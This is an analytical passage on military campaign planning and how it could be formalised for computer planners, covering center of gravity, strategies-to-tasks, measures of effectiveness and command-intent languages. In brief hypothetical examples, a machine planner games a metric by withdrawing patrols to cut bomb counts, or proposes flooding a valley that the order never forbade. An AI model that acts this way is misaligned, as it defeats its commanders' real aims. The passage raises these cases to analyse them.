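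The answer depends on which links the analyst draws. Suppose an army consists of a headquarters, a fuel depot and three divisions, and $f$ counts the pairs of nodes that can still reach each other through the network. With all five nodes in place, $f$ is ten. The headquarters sends orders to the other four nodes, and the depot sends fuel to the other four.

| Links on the diagram | Pairs left without the headquarters | Pairs left without the depot | Pairs left without one division |
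|---|---|---|---|
| Orders only | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Fuel only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If an analyst maps only the flow of orders, the center of gravity is the headquarters. If the analyst maps only the flow of fuel, it is the depot. Mapping both leaves no center, because every node then appears equally expendable. This result is absurd because the measure treats orders and fuel as substitutes, when a division needs both. To correct it, the analyst has to list what each division requires, which is the third step of Strange's chain.

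Missing links are also a problem, because an enemy hides its most important connections first. A diagram based on intercepted telephone calls puts a commander who relies on couriers at the edge of the network or leaves him out. The enemy can also change the network after an attack by promoting a deputy or opening another depot. Samal notes that in Iraq after 2003 the center of gravity moved from the Republican Guard to insurgent networks and militias, most of which would not have appeared in any diagram of the prewar army.

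Removing nodes one at a time can also miss the best attack. If either of two bridges can carry all of an army's supplies, an attacker must destroy both to stop the army, but the formula gives each bridge a score of zero because losing it alone has no effect. A program can search for the best pair or group instead, but the result is a set of targets, closer to Horner's twelve than to Clausewitz's single center of gravity.

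War on the Rocks' *Decline of Operational Art* (2025) is more hopeful. It proposes that artificial intelligence could map the relationships between an enemy's capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities and highlight its centers of gravity. Such tools would, in its view, offset human bias with objective, data-driven assessments, but it doesn't report a trial of one. Software could draw more links than a staff can, and redraw them faster, but somebody still has to choose what counts as a link and what $f$ measures. A government that wants to eliminate a rival's navy needs a different $f$ from one that wants to remove the rival's regime.

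### Repair it, drop it or argue with it

Eikmeier divides the dispute into three camps. Traditionalists such as Echevarria want to return to what Clausewitz meant. Rejectionists want to drop the concept. They include Alex Ryan of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, who called it "so abstract to be meaningless", and Mark Cancian, a Marine colonel who published "Centers of Gravity Are a Myth" in 1998. Accommodators, including Strange, Vego and Eikmeier, want a version that planners can use.

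The camps overlap despite their labels. Echevarria wrote in 2003 that the American military would do better to abandon the concept than to keep applying it where it didn't fit, and in 2012 he wanted officers to learn "when not to bother" looking for a center of gravity. Mitchell would stop requiring planners to identify one, because modern forces fight in so many domains and places that no single source of strength stands out. But he would let them keep Strange's analysis of capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities, and apply it to every domain and level of command.

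Other recent writers blame the users. The War on the Rocks article describes a 2022 Pentagon wargame about a Chinese invasion of the Philippines, in which its author was a planner on the losing American side. The planners confused decision points, where a commander must make a choice, with decisive points, and never connected their lines of effort to China's center of gravity. The article recommends better education and better software. Samal wants Indian field formations to include center-of-gravity analysis in every planning briefing and wargame, with officers using several methods to check one another. The newsletter spencerguard, in *What Are Iran's Centers of Gravity and How Are They Being Attacked?*, calls Strange's framework essential for understanding Operation Epic Fury.

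A lost wargame is weak evidence for the concept, since planners who scatter their forces will probably lose no matter which theory they use. A better argument for keeping the concept is that it makes a staff justify its targets. Huba Wass de Czege, a retired Army general whom Echevarria quotes, says that it quickly exposes some vulnerabilities as "interesting but a waste of resources", because attacking them achieves nothing useful. Mitchell's version could lose this benefit, because a list of every weakness in every domain would be very long and the staff would still need a reason to attack one before another.

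For a machine planner, Mitchell's proposal is nevertheless the better starting point. Strange's chain translates well into the preconditions and effects that planning programs use, and a program with a goal and a good model of the enemy can compare targets without calling any of them the center. Staff officers could still propose a center as a hypothesis, such as "if the Guard breaks, Iraq will leave Kuwait", and ask the program what else would have to be true. They would learn more from that than from a program that only named the Guard, because the hypothesis includes the political result the attack is supposed to produce.

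## Breaking political aims down into objectives and lines of effort

A staff that wants to bomb the Republican Guard ought to be able to explain how destroying it would advance the U.S. president's aims. In the 1990s the U.S. Air Force began writing down such explanations using a method from the RAND Corporation called strategies-to-tasks. RAND is a research institute that does much of its work for the American military. Planners break a national goal into objectives, and each objective into smaller ones, until they reach tasks that particular aircraft can do.

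### From national survival to an airbase

RAND first developed the method to help decide which weapons to buy. Kent's *Concepts of Operations* (1983) set out an early version that ran from national objectives to the deployment of forces. By 1990 members of Congress were complaining that the Pentagon's purchases had little to do with any strategy. Kent and Simons, in *A Framework for Enhancing Operational Capabilities*, promised "a clear audit trail" from the nation's goals to each military task. Air campaign planners then adopted the method for use in war.

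Valente, Gil and Swartout, in *INSPECT*, a paper on a program that checks air plans for errors, reproduce an example published in 1994:

| Level | Objective |
|---|---|
| National goal | Maintain survival |
| National security objective | Deter or defeat aggression |
| National military objective | Deter or defeat large-scale regional military aggression |
| Campaign objective | Attain air superiority |
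| Operational objective | Suppress the enemy's ability to launch air sorties |
| Operational task | Destroy key hardened support facilities at airbases |

F-15E fighter-bombers with laser-guided bombs would carry out the task at the bottom, with tankers and radar aircraft supporting them.

A planner reads down the table to see how to do something and up to see why. Air superiority is an end for the air commander but a means for the theater commander. The economist Charles Hitch had made this point at RAND decades earlier in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), which found no essential difference between means and ends in such a hierarchy. Lykke's three terms therefore apply at every level, and one headquarters' way becomes the end for the headquarters below it.

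Before this, air planners usually listed possible targets, chose some of them, and assigned aircraft and bombs. They didn't have to say what attacking a target would achieve, and some choices hurt the campaign. Valente and his colleagues give the example of destroying a bridge early on that friendly forces could have used later. Chalupsky and MacGregor (2002), in *Ontologies, Knowledge Bases and Knowledge Management*, add that the older approach made little sense for operations such as famine relief, which have no targets. An objective such as bringing relief to refugees can be broken down into tasks as easily as air superiority can.

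The method was less successful as a way to run the whole service. RAND proposed a common planning framework based on it, but the Air Force declined, partly because the framework's planning areas were confusing, according to RAND's *Defining a Common Planning Framework for the Air Force*.

### When the pieces add up

Call the parent objective $P$, its children $c_1$ to $c_n$, and the planners' assumptions $A$. A decomposition is sound if the parent is true whenever the assumptions and all the children are:

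$$A \land c_1 \land c_2 \land \dots \land c_n \Rightarrow P$$

The claim that a military end state leads to a political aim if diplomats and police do their part has the same form. The military end state is one child of the political aim, and the work of the diplomats and police supplies the others.

Kent and Simons come close to this rule when they ask for tasks that "collectively" achieve an objective. They also argue that planners who have worked from the top down can "integrate upward", but that doesn't follow. Working down ensures that every task serves some objective, but the tasks under an objective may still not be enough to achieve it.

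In their own example, they list six tasks for suppressing enemy air sorties: crater the runways, mine the operating surfaces, damage the base's infrastructure, damage aircraft in the open, damage aircraft in shelters, and "pin down" takeoffs. They don't state whether a force has to do all six. A force that can keep the runways closed for the whole war doesn't need to damage the aircraft in shelters. For a program to use the list, the notation has to specify whether "and" or "or" joins the tasks, or whether some total amount of damage is enough.

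A force can also complete every task on its list without achieving the objective those tasks were meant to serve. Kent and Simons divide control of the air into suppressing enemy sorties, defeating attacks by aircraft and missiles, and defeating air defenses. The 1994 example covers only the first. An air force that grounded every enemy plane could still lose its own planes to missiles fired from the ground. Adding the missing objectives solves this only until the enemy finds a substitute. In the summer of 1966 American aircraft destroyed about 70 percent of North Vietnam's large oil storage sites, but the North had already spread fuel around the country in drums and small tanks, and it kept sending men and supplies south.

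Children can interfere with each other too. Suppose one objective is to stop enemy reinforcements from crossing a river and another is to send friendly troops over it. Either is achievable alone, but bombing the bridge achieves the first and removes a precondition of the second. The soundness rule rejects a decomposition only if the children can all be true while the parent is false, so a decomposition whose children can never all be true together passes. A planner therefore has to check separately that some plan can make all the children true at once.

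Finally, an assumption can stop being true. Destroying the support facilities at an enemy's airbases may ground its air force as long as no neighbor lends it other bases. If a neighbor does, sorties resume even though the facilities are still in ruins. Jay Kreighbaum, an Air Force officer who studied how planners link targets to objectives, uses the word "mechanism" for the belief that hitting a target will produce an effect, together with the reasons for that belief. His diagram of the process puts an assumption at every link. Assumptions near the top matter most because more of the plan depends on them. Kent and Simons built their European example on the need to stop the Soviet Union from dominating Western Europe, a need that ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

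### Five links at 90 percent

The 1994 example has five links between its six levels. If each link holds with probability 0.9, and the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Even if planners are 90 percent sure of each step, they should be only 59 percent sure that destroying the airbase facilities serves national survival in the way the chain describes. The chance of national survival is a different number, because the country may survive without this air raid.

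Real links are not independent. Planners often rely on the same intelligence for several of them, so if the enemy has twice as many aircraft as they think, the links from facilities to sorties and from sorties to air superiority could both fail. If the five links always failed together, the whole chain would hold 90 percent of the time. If they never failed together, it would hold only 50 percent of the time. This might happen if the enemy had a different countermove for each link but could carry out only one. A program that multiplies the probabilities could therefore be too pessimistic by 31 percentage points or too optimistic by 9.

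The figure of 0.9 is also much easier to defend at the lowest level, because the Air Force can test laser-guided bombs against concrete on a range but cannot run a similar test of whether air superiority deters aggression.

### The machine version

Since the 1970s computer scientists have built planners that work downward in a similar way, using hierarchical task networks. Such a program starts with a task to perform, where the simple planner described earlier starts with a goal. It also has a library of methods, each of which is a recipe for one task:

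$$m = \big(t,\ \text{pre}(m),\ \langle t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k \rangle\big)$$

With the method $m$, the program can perform the task $t$ by performing $t_1$ to $t_k$ in order, provided the preconditions $\text{pre}(m)$ hold. The program replaces $t$ with these subtasks and breaks them down in the same way until only actions that someone can carry out directly remain. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another method. More elaborate versions let some subtasks happen in any order.

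The traveler who left a passport in the drawer would do better with this kind of planner. A method for "fly abroad" might be to fetch the passport, get to the airport and board the plane. The program doesn't have to work out what travelers need, because the person who wrote the method already knew.

The program can also catch some interference, because it checks each action's preconditions. If bombing the bridge would strand friendly troops, it can send them across first or choose another method. It is much worse at detecting when the subtasks won't achieve the purpose of the parent task. In the standard version, a plan is a solution if it comes from the methods and every action in it is executable, even if it doesn't achieve the original task's purpose. Given a method for attaining air superiority that consists only of destroying airbase facilities, the program will return a bombing plan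 without checking whether it would attain air superiority. A programmer can add a test for air superiority in the final state, which seems well worth doing, although the test is only as good as the program's model of the enemy.

Russ and Valente report in *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions* that air planners in the 1990s were wary of automatic planning systems such as SIPE, an early example. The planners wanted to control each part of the plan and to understand in detail why each objective had been divided as it was.

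### The Strategy Development Assistant

Russ and Valente worked on a compromise at the University of Southern California, with funding from DARPA. Their Strategy Development Assistant suggested ways to break down an objective and left the decisions to the planner. Its templates, which resemble the methods in a task network, came from an expert's theory of air campaigns. The planner used it in four steps:

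1. The planner picks an objective in the plan and asks for help. The program looks for templates that fit the objective and the current situation, which it reads from databases.
2. The program displays the decompositions it has found, and the planner chooses one.
3. The planner adds or removes sub-objectives, using the assumptions that the program lists under each.
4. The program puts the result into the plan, where the planner can still change anything.

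The assumptions are the most useful part. Chalupsky and MacGregor show them for the objective of protecting friendly shipping lanes. One possible sub-objective was to defend the lanes against attack from the sea, which the program recommended only if this condition was true:

$$(d \land n \land r) \lor (b \land n \land r)$$

Here $d$ means that the enemy can damage ships using sea power, $b$ that it can capture them, $n$ that it has naval forces suited to attacking or boarding them, and $r$ that those forces are within range. The databases showed no enemy ships within range, so $r$ was false and the program left the sub-objective out.

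In a 1998 demonstration, the user told the program that the enemy could not damage shipping from the air. The program withdrew its recommendations to defend the shipping lanes against air attack and to reduce enemy air sorties. A user could also override a recommendation directly, but changing the assumption was better because it gave the program the reason, which it could then apply elsewhere.

The program kept these records after the planner had finished. If enemy ships later came within range, it could warn that the plan now needed the sub-objective that the planner had left out. If a threat disappeared, it could recommend removing the sub-objective that dealt with it. These records handle lapsed assumptions better than a written plan does, because a list of objectives doesn't show a staff officer what was left out.

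It offers less protection against the other two failures. Each recorded assumption concerns whether a sub-objective is relevant, not whether the sub-objectives together are enough. The program also depends on its databases. A database can track ships, but somebody would have to notice that an ally's parliament was about to close its ports and enter that information. Chalupsky and MacGregor believe the program helps planners write better plans faster, but a demonstration can't establish that.

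### Lines of effort and who gets the aircraft

Unlike strategies-to-tasks, which sorts work by level, lines of effort sort it by purpose. In a campaign to stabilize a country, a staff might draw one line for security, another for local government and a third for the economy, each with its tasks in order. The security line might run from joint patrols to training the police to giving them responsibility for the streets. Lines of effort suit problems with no front line, and they let a commander put a different person in charge of each purpose. The U.S. government's 2014 strategy against the Islamic State had nine lines of effort.

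Each line of effort has an order within it, but the definition sets no priority between lines. This matters when two lines need the same resource. Suppose a commander has 10 helicopters, and the security line needs 7 to succeed while the government line needs 6. If the commander splits the helicopters equally, both lines fail.

Whether the commander needs to rank the lines of effort depends on how they contribute to the end state. If the end state requires both, ranking them won't help, and the staff should report that the plan is impossible with 10 helicopters. If either is enough, the commander should choose the one that needs fewer resources. If success on one line is worth having without the other, somebody has to decide which success is worth more. Commanders can name a "main effort", which gets first call on resources, but this doesn't settle how much to take from the other lines to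 support it.

Kent and Simons leave the same question to the commander, who has to weigh what each force could achieve elsewhere. Air Force experts who advised Valente's team doubted that anyone could put the rules for ranking targets into words. The team later concluded that a target's priority comes from the objectives it serves. This improves on ranking targets one by one, but the priority of each objective then depends on the level above it. Only the political aim is above the lines of effort, so only a political leader can say whether a safer capital is worth a weaker government. *A Strategies-to-Tasks Framework for Planning and Executing Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren, 2007) proposed adding relative utilities to the hierarchy, which gives a program numbers to work with, but someone still has to choose them.

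### Measures of effectiveness

The last link connects an objective to the evidence that a force has achieved it. Staffs distinguish measures of performance, which record whether units did their tasks, from measures of effectiveness, which indicate whether the tasks produced the desired condition. For the airbase, the number of buildings destroyed is a measure of performance, while the number of sorties the enemy flies each day is a measure of effectiveness.

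Good measures are harder to find toward the top of the hierarchy. Analysts can count sorties, but when deterrence succeeds, there is no event to count. Kreighbaum observes that more indirect effects are harder to measure, and that planners tend to discount effects they can't measure. He thinks this partly explains why planners so often target enemy forces.

Measurement became central to American strategy in Vietnam. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was the main force behind this, according to CNA, a research organization that advises the U.S. Navy. But the measurements could mislead badly. Kapstein's *Military Metrics* describes a congressional group that looked at each side's casualties and doubted that North Vietnam could bear the punishment much longer, but Saigon fell within nine months of the group's report.

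Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine officer, criticized the practice in a 2012 monograph on Vietnam and Afghanistan. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarizes his complaint as overreliance on aggregated numbers. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the monograph, also titled *Embracing the Fog of War*, lists three problems he described: headquarters chose the wrong things to count, units counted them inaccurately or inconsistently, and people misread the totals. Connable also thought central measurement was poorly suited to a kind of war that units fight differently in every district.

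The reviewer goes further and argues that perfect data wouldn't solve the problem, because the same number can have opposite meanings. More roadside bombs might be an enemy's last gasp in one village and a sign of new arrivals in another. A small invented example shows what adding them up does:

| District | Bombs last month | Bombs this month | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 20 | Insurgents are losing and lashing out |
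| South | 20 | 10 | Insurgents have taken over and need fewer bombs |
| Total | 30 | 30 | "No change" |

Headquarters sees a stalemate, although one district is nearly won and the other is lost. Better weights can't fix this, because the total depends on a count that should be treated as progress in one district and as a setback in the other.

People also change their behavior to improve a measure. War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?* cites Vietnam's body counts as a perverse incentive, and the reviewer of Connable's book warns of "winning the metric but losing the campaign". A machine planner would be worse than a battalion staff, because it would search systematically for the easiest way to improve the measure. If told to reduce roadside bombs, it might recommend withdrawing all patrols.

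Other analysts of the war in Afghanistan shared Connable's low opinion of the results. Schroden (2011), in *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, thought attempts to measure progress were doing more harm than good. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, called the process untrustworthy but thought regional commanders had the authority and means to fix it.

Connable proposes contextual assessment, in which units report what has changed in their own area and explain what they think it means. Each higher headquarters adds its own account and keeps the ones below it, so a general who doubts a conclusion can trace it back to the district it came from. This preserves information that a total would lose, but it gives local commanders more room to flatter their own performance, and a legislator who asks whether the war is going well gets many written reports instead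 of a short answer.

A specification could borrow from both Connable and the Strategy Development Assistant by attaching to each measure the assumption that makes it meaningful. For example, the assumption that fewer bombs mean better security might hold in a district as long as government officials still sleep there. If they start leaving at night, the program should stop counting the fall in bombs as progress and ask the district's commander what has happened.

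## Formal languages for objectives and commander's intent

A program can attach an assumption to an objective only if it can interpret the objective, which the Air Force's planning software couldn't do in the mid-1990s. Planners built their hierarchies in an editor called the Air Campaign Planning Tool and typed each objective as an ordinary sentence, which the editor stored as uninterpreted text. Army orders had the same problem because most of their important content was prose. Researchers worked on the two cases separately and wrote a small formal language for each.

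### A grammar for air objectives

The University of Southern California team behind INSPECT, the program that checks air plans for errors, first considered having the computer interpret the planners' English. The team judged this too hard, but the planners refused to write in a form very different from their own. *A representation and library for objectives in air campaign plans* (Valente, Swartout and Gil, July 1996) proposed a case grammar as a compromise. In a case grammar, an idea from linguistics, each verb takes a small number of roles, such as the thing acted on.

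It worked because air planners write in a narrow way. Fewer than 30 verbs covered their objectives, and each verb limited what could follow it. "Destroy", for example, usually took a physical object such as a missile launch site. In outline, the rule is

$$\text{objective} \rightarrow \text{verb} + \text{roles} + [\text{area}] + [\text{time}] + [\text{sequence}] + [\text{resources}]$$

where square brackets mark the parts a planner may leave out. Two objectives of the kind planners typed into the editor come apart like this:

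| Part | "Destroy petroleum distribution facilities before the 15th day of the campaign" | "Gain air superiority in the western region" |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | Destroy | Gain |
| Role | Petroleum distribution facilities (an object) | Air superiority (a state) |
| Area | Blank | The western region |
| Time | Before day 15 | Blank |
| Sequence | Blank | Blank |
| Resources | Blank | Blank |

The first objective is close to a goal test. Given a list of the facilities and a definition of "destroyed", a program could check each one at the end of day 14. The second also parses, but air superiority is a matter of degree, and the grammar doesn't specify how much is enough.

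Blanks in the form are also a problem, because a blank could mean "no limit", "the usual limits" or "not yet decided". An officer who reads the fuel objective assumes that it means the enemy's military supply and that the usual rules of attack apply. But nothing in the objective would stop a program from attacking the depot that heats a hospital or, on a literal reading, any filling station in the country. Separate entries for the three meanings would help.

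The team also built an editor that suggested valid ways to finish a sentence. Valente, Blythe and colleagues explain in *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems* that planners could still type free text when they needed to, though most automated checks would not work on an objective written that way.

Writing the grammar led the team's military advisers, from the Pentagon's Checkmate planning group, to re-examine their own habits. They decided to ban "conduct operations", a common objective, because everything in an air campaign is conducting operations. An objective that every possible plan satisfies gives no reason to prefer one plan to another. The officers had to notice this themselves, because the grammar would have allowed the phrase if they had left it on the list. It also allows "maintain survival", the national goal at the top of the Air Force's own example.

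### What INSPECT checked

The team offered its advisers six jobs that a program might do. The advisers chose consistency checking, and the team later added checks for completeness and rough feasibility. The other three jobs were checking compliance with doctrine, checking compliance with rules of engagement, and ranking targets. The advisers saw doctrine as a potential quagmire. Checking compliance with rules of engagement would have needed information that wasn't readily available online, and the advisers doubted that anyone could explain how to rank targets.

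INSPECT therefore examined the goals but not the score or many of the hard constraints. Better databases could make it possible to check rules of engagement, but they wouldn't supply a ranking rule, because nobody can state one.

| Problem | What INSPECT looked for |
|---|---|
| Missing link | An objective that serves nothing above it, or has nothing below it |
| Missing basics | No objective for one of the basic tenets of air power, such as protecting the force |
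| Too many parents | One objective attached to many higher ones |
| Impossible order | Timing rules that contradict each other |
| No suitable aircraft | A mission that none of the available aircraft can fly adequately |
| Incoherent decomposition | A sub-objective broader than the objective it is supposed to serve |

The grammar made the last check possible because it let a program compare objectives part by part. If a planner puts "destroy missile launch sites" under "destroy missile launch sites in the western region", the verb and object match, but the lower objective has no area, so it is broader than the one above it. INSPECT labeled each problem a warning, a caution or a note, as pilots' manuals do, then explained it and suggested a fix.

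The advisers had proposed these checks because they expected beginners to make such mistakes, but INSPECT found errors in every plan the advisers themselves had written. Air plans contain hundreds or thousands of objectives, so even experts miss things. This is a strong argument for having a checker, but most of the checks concern form, so a plan could pass all of them and still pursue the wrong aim.

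In INSPECT, an objective's purpose is whatever stands above it in the hierarchy. The program requires a parent, but a hurried planner can meet this requirement by attaching a stray objective to any broad one. INSPECT also flags objectives with too many parents as possible mistakes. Valente and colleagues found that planners sometimes added the extra links to stress an objective's priority, which the grammar had no way to express.

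### Who, what, when, where and why

Battle Management Language began with the U.S. Army's modeling and simulation office, which wanted to send orders straight from a headquarters computer to a simulated force, and eventually to robots. In 1999 the office published a first standard that organized doctrinal terms under five questions: who, what, when, where and why. *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability* (Tolk, Hieb and colleagues, 2005) describes a prototype that started from a real brigade order written at the Army's National Training Center. The user wrote a battalion's order in the new language and sent it to a simulator, which carried it out.

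Per Gustavsson, an engineer at the Swedish company Saab, reproduces part of a division's order in this form. Gustavsson (2009), in *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML*, has these three entries among others:

| Who | What | When | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st mechanized brigade | Attacks | On order | In its zone | To fix the first enemy regiment |
| 2nd mechanized brigade | Attacks | On order | In its zone | To penetrate the second enemy regiment |
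| 1st armored brigade | Follows the 2nd brigade, ready to take over its task | On order | In its zone | To seize Objective Slam |

The first two rows differ only in the unit and the reason. Fixing an enemy means stopping it from moving away, so the first brigade can ease off once the regiment opposite is pinned down. The second brigade has to break through. A commander with only the first four columns might fight the wrong kind of attack.

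But each reason is itself a military task. The table includes no reason for seizing Objective Slam. That would have to come from the headquarters above, whose own reason would probably be another task. The reasons become political only near the top, where orders are mostly prose.

There is a simple way to find out whether a "why" field constrains a program. Call the rest of the order $o$ and the plan that the program returns $\pi(o, \text{why})$. The field does some work only if changing it can change the plan:

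$$\pi(o, \text{why}_1) \neq \pi(o, \text{why}_2) \quad \text{for some } o, \text{why}_1, \text{why}_2$$

If changing the last column of an order never changes what the receiving system does, that column is only a comment. The language can't guarantee that the column has an effect because, as Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) point out in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, a shared language cannot dictate how each receiving system carries out a plan. Two simulators could accept the same order, and one might ignore that column.

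The language's designers required it to be unambiguous without limiting what a commander could express. These requirements conflict because commanders often leave their intent open on purpose, so that subordinates can use their initiative. Tolk and colleagues suggest a solution in their discussion of scouting reports, where they argue that information may be ambiguous as long as its representation isn't. A scout can report "10 to 12 soldiers, likely hostile" in a format that records the uncertainty precisely. A headquarters could likewise list two readings of an aim and record that the president hasn't chosen between them.

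Supporters described the language as a way to turn the commander's intent into data. But Tolk, Hieb and their coauthors explained in a footnote to the 2005 paper that they used "intent" to mean everything a machine needs to carry out what the commander wants, including ordinary tasks. They expected the paragraph headed "commander's intent" to remain free text.

### Command intent in the lexical grammar

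The five questions leave a lot ambiguous. "Where", for example, might mean where the unit is or where it should act. Ulrich Schade, a German linguist, and Michael Hieb, an American computer scientist, addressed this in their Command and Control Lexical Grammar by giving each verb its own rule, much as INSPECT's grammar does. "Advance" requires a route, and "defend" requires a place. Each task also has a label, so the reason given for one task can be "in order to enable" another.

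A program can use a reason that refers to another task in the plan. Suppose one battalion must seize a bridge to enable a brigade to cross the river. If the brigade crosses somewhere else, the program can trace the battalion's task to the brigade's and check whether anyone still needs the bridge. It can't do this with a reason like "to reassure the population", which doesn't refer to another task.

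The grammar also has a rule for what it calls command intent, which it divides as the U.S. Army's planning manual does:

$$\text{command intent} \rightarrow (\text{expanded purpose}) \; (\text{key tasks}) \; [\text{end state}]$$

The expanded purpose covers the wider reasons for the operation, and the key tasks are those the force must do whatever happens to the plan. Gustavsson's version of the rule puts the purpose and the key tasks in round brackets, which normally mark something optional in the grammar's notation. The end state is unbracketed and is the only part he goes on to formalize.

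His example concerns a brigade in Sweden that needs the harbor at Oxelösund and the nearby airport at Skavsta. In prose, the end state requires that ships can use the harbor without risk of attack from sea, air or ground. The airport must be working and usable by friendly aircraft, and it must be secure enough that direct fire, surface-to-air missiles and mortars "can not affect" it. At least one main supply route must be open between the harbor and the airport.

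Gustavsson translates part of the airport's requirements into three lines, each in force from a stated date:

1. A status report gives the airport as operational.
2. A status report gives friendly air assets at the airport as operational.
3. There is no event report of mortar fire at the airport.

The end state has become a set of reports that the commander hopes to receive. This is a neat solution, because the grammar already had rules for reports and a headquarters computer could match incoming messages against the list. The third line has lost something, though. If the reports are accurate, then

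$$\text{mortars can't hit the airport} \Rightarrow \text{no mortar fire} \Rightarrow \text{no report of mortar fire}$$

and neither arrow works in reverse. The prose asks for the first condition and the formal version tests the last. An enemy mortar company could sit within range of the runway, waiting for the first transport aircraft, and the end state would be true. It would also be true if nobody was at the airport to report the shelling. To express "can not", the program needs a model of what the enemy could do next, as it did for a country that must be "unable" to attack.

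The harbor condition is even harder to formalize. No port in a war zone is free of risk, so an officer reads "without risking" as "with an acceptable risk to". A formal version has to state that acceptable risk as a number, which may determine how many ships and missile batteries the brigade requests.

### A commander's style

Gustavsson also wanted a program to choose actions from the intent. To suppress the mortars, the brigade could act against the enemy company in three ways, using either infantry or aircraft. The example gives each combination a likelihood of success:

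| Action against the enemy company | Mechanized infantry company | Two Gripen fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

A program that chooses only by the likelihoods sends the fighters to destroy the company. Gustavsson then adds "expressives", which describe the commander's style. This commander prefers to use little violence, and doctrine counts disrupting or diverting an enemy as less violent than destroying it. With "destroy" ruled out, the best choice is for the infantry to disrupt the company, and the chance of success falls from 90 to 60 percent.

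Few formal languages for orders have tried to capture how a commander wants something done, and the attempt is worthwhile. But "low" could be a hard constraint or a penalty in the score, so the program can't tell whether the commander would accept that 30-point drop.

It is also odd to treat the limit on force as part of the commander's personality. Gustavsson's list of style traits includes diplomacy, ethics and norms alongside risk taking and creativity. But a brigade may use little force because its government is negotiating a ceasefire, whatever its commander is like. If the program stores that limit as the commander's style, replacing the commander's profile could erase it.

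The thesis *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*, from De Montfort University, reports demonstrations in which existing command systems and simulators exchanged, displayed and executed intent in a formal notation. These demonstrations test whether the messages get through and run. It is harder to determine whether the notation still helps once the plan has failed. Testing that would require making the plan fail halfway through an exercise, for example by destroying a bridge it depends on, and observing how the program responds.

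### Qualifiers, emphasis and implied limits

By 2009 the language's developers had listed many things it needed to express. Tolk and colleagues wanted it to include prohibitions, such as "do not cross phase line Alpha", which a language made of tasks can easily leave out. A person readily understands an order to march from A to B while avoiding C, but a program needs one test for reaching B and another for staying out of C. Rules of engagement were still free text in command systems, while simulators had their own versions built in. Their paper proposed a table specifying which task a system should do next when a given event occurred.

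Qualifiers are hard to translate into a formal language because their meaning depends on the situation. A commander might order an attack once supplies are "sufficient". Tolk and colleagues note that the amount of fuel needed depends on terrain, weather and the type of operation, while the amount of ammunition depends on the enemy and how well trained the troops are. The translator has to replace one word with a formula. An officer who knows the ground would adjust the amounts without being asked, but the formula accounts only for the factors someone included.

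Two systems can each define a term and still disagree about when it applies. Tolk and colleagues describe two systems that assess whether a breakthrough battle succeeded. One counts the forces remaining in the objective area, and the other compares the two sides' combat power at the end. Suppose the first requires 500 attackers in the area and the second requires the attackers to have a three-to-one advantage. If 400 attackers finish in the area against 100 defenders of similar quality, the first system records a failure and the second a success. Tolk and colleagues conclude that a language has to transmit the formula along with the term.

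A commander's emphasis is easily lost when an order is formalized. "Above all, keep the runway usable" could mean that no plan may damage the runway, that the runway decides between otherwise equal plans, or that it counts for more than other goals. In speech, the commander's tone and the rest of the briefing usually make the meaning clear. If the program receives the order as a list of tasks, keeping the runway usable is just one of them.

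Implied limits, like the vase in the robot's path, are harder to translate because they don't appear in the text. Nobody writes "don't flood the valley" in an order to stop an armored column, so a program that knows about the dam may well propose flooding the valley. A bigger vocabulary can't solve this by itself, because someone still has to anticipate the bad plan or see it proposed and object.

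### From C-BML to C2SIM

The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, an international body that writes standards for military simulation, took up the multinational version, Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML). It planned to develop a data model first, then a grammar, then an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. In March 2009, Gustavsson, Heib and colleagues offered their notation for intent to this effort and to a related standard for describing scenarios (*Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism*).

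Progress was slow. In *Operations Intent and Effects Model*, Moore, Gustavsson and colleagues (2011) complained that digital formats, including forthcoming ones, often omitted intent and effects or stored them as free text. In *Implementing a Standards Development Framework for the Coalition Battle Management Language*, Heffner and Gupton (2013) were still presenting a framework for developing the standard. The organization approved the first phase in 2014, then merged C-BML with the scenario standard to form C2SIM, which was approved in 2020.

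C2SIM starts from an ontology, with a core that every user shares and extensions for fields such as land operations. Systems use it to exchange the starting situation, orders and reports. This helps coalitions, whose members can send one order to several countries' simulators without anyone retyping it.

A coalition could add a concept called "political purpose" to its ontology, but the members would have to agree on what may go in it. Doctrine manuals define verbs such as "seize" in terms that armies have settled on over decades of use, but they don't define a goal such as "a stable neighbor". Allies fighting the same war may prefer not to compare their own definitions of that goal.

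More recent work lets the officer write freely, an option the INSPECT team rejected as too hard. *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that picks out the relevant information in a written intent and turns it into a measure of effectiveness that a computer can calculate. The measure could then score courses of action in a simulated battle, but first the tool shows the commander how it has interpreted the intent, as a subordinate does in a "back brief" after receiving orders. Platoon commanders from the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood, and they valued the feedback.

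Their approval is modest evidence of accuracy, and a platoon's intent mostly concerns ground and enemy positions. The back brief looks more useful than any of the grammars for catching lost meaning, provided it shows the commander consequences instead of notation. Few commanders would spot the flaw in "no event report of mortar fire", but most would object at once if the program showed them that the enemy's mortars could stay within range of the runway as long as they didn't fire.

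## Scoring outcomes with value models

A commander may reluctantly choose a plan that leaves enemy mortars within range of a runway because the alternative would kill more people or take another month. A goal test can't distinguish between two plans that both pass or both fail, so the program needs a score. Decision analysts calculate one with a value model, a formula that combines how well an outcome meets each of several objectives into a single number.

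### Values before options

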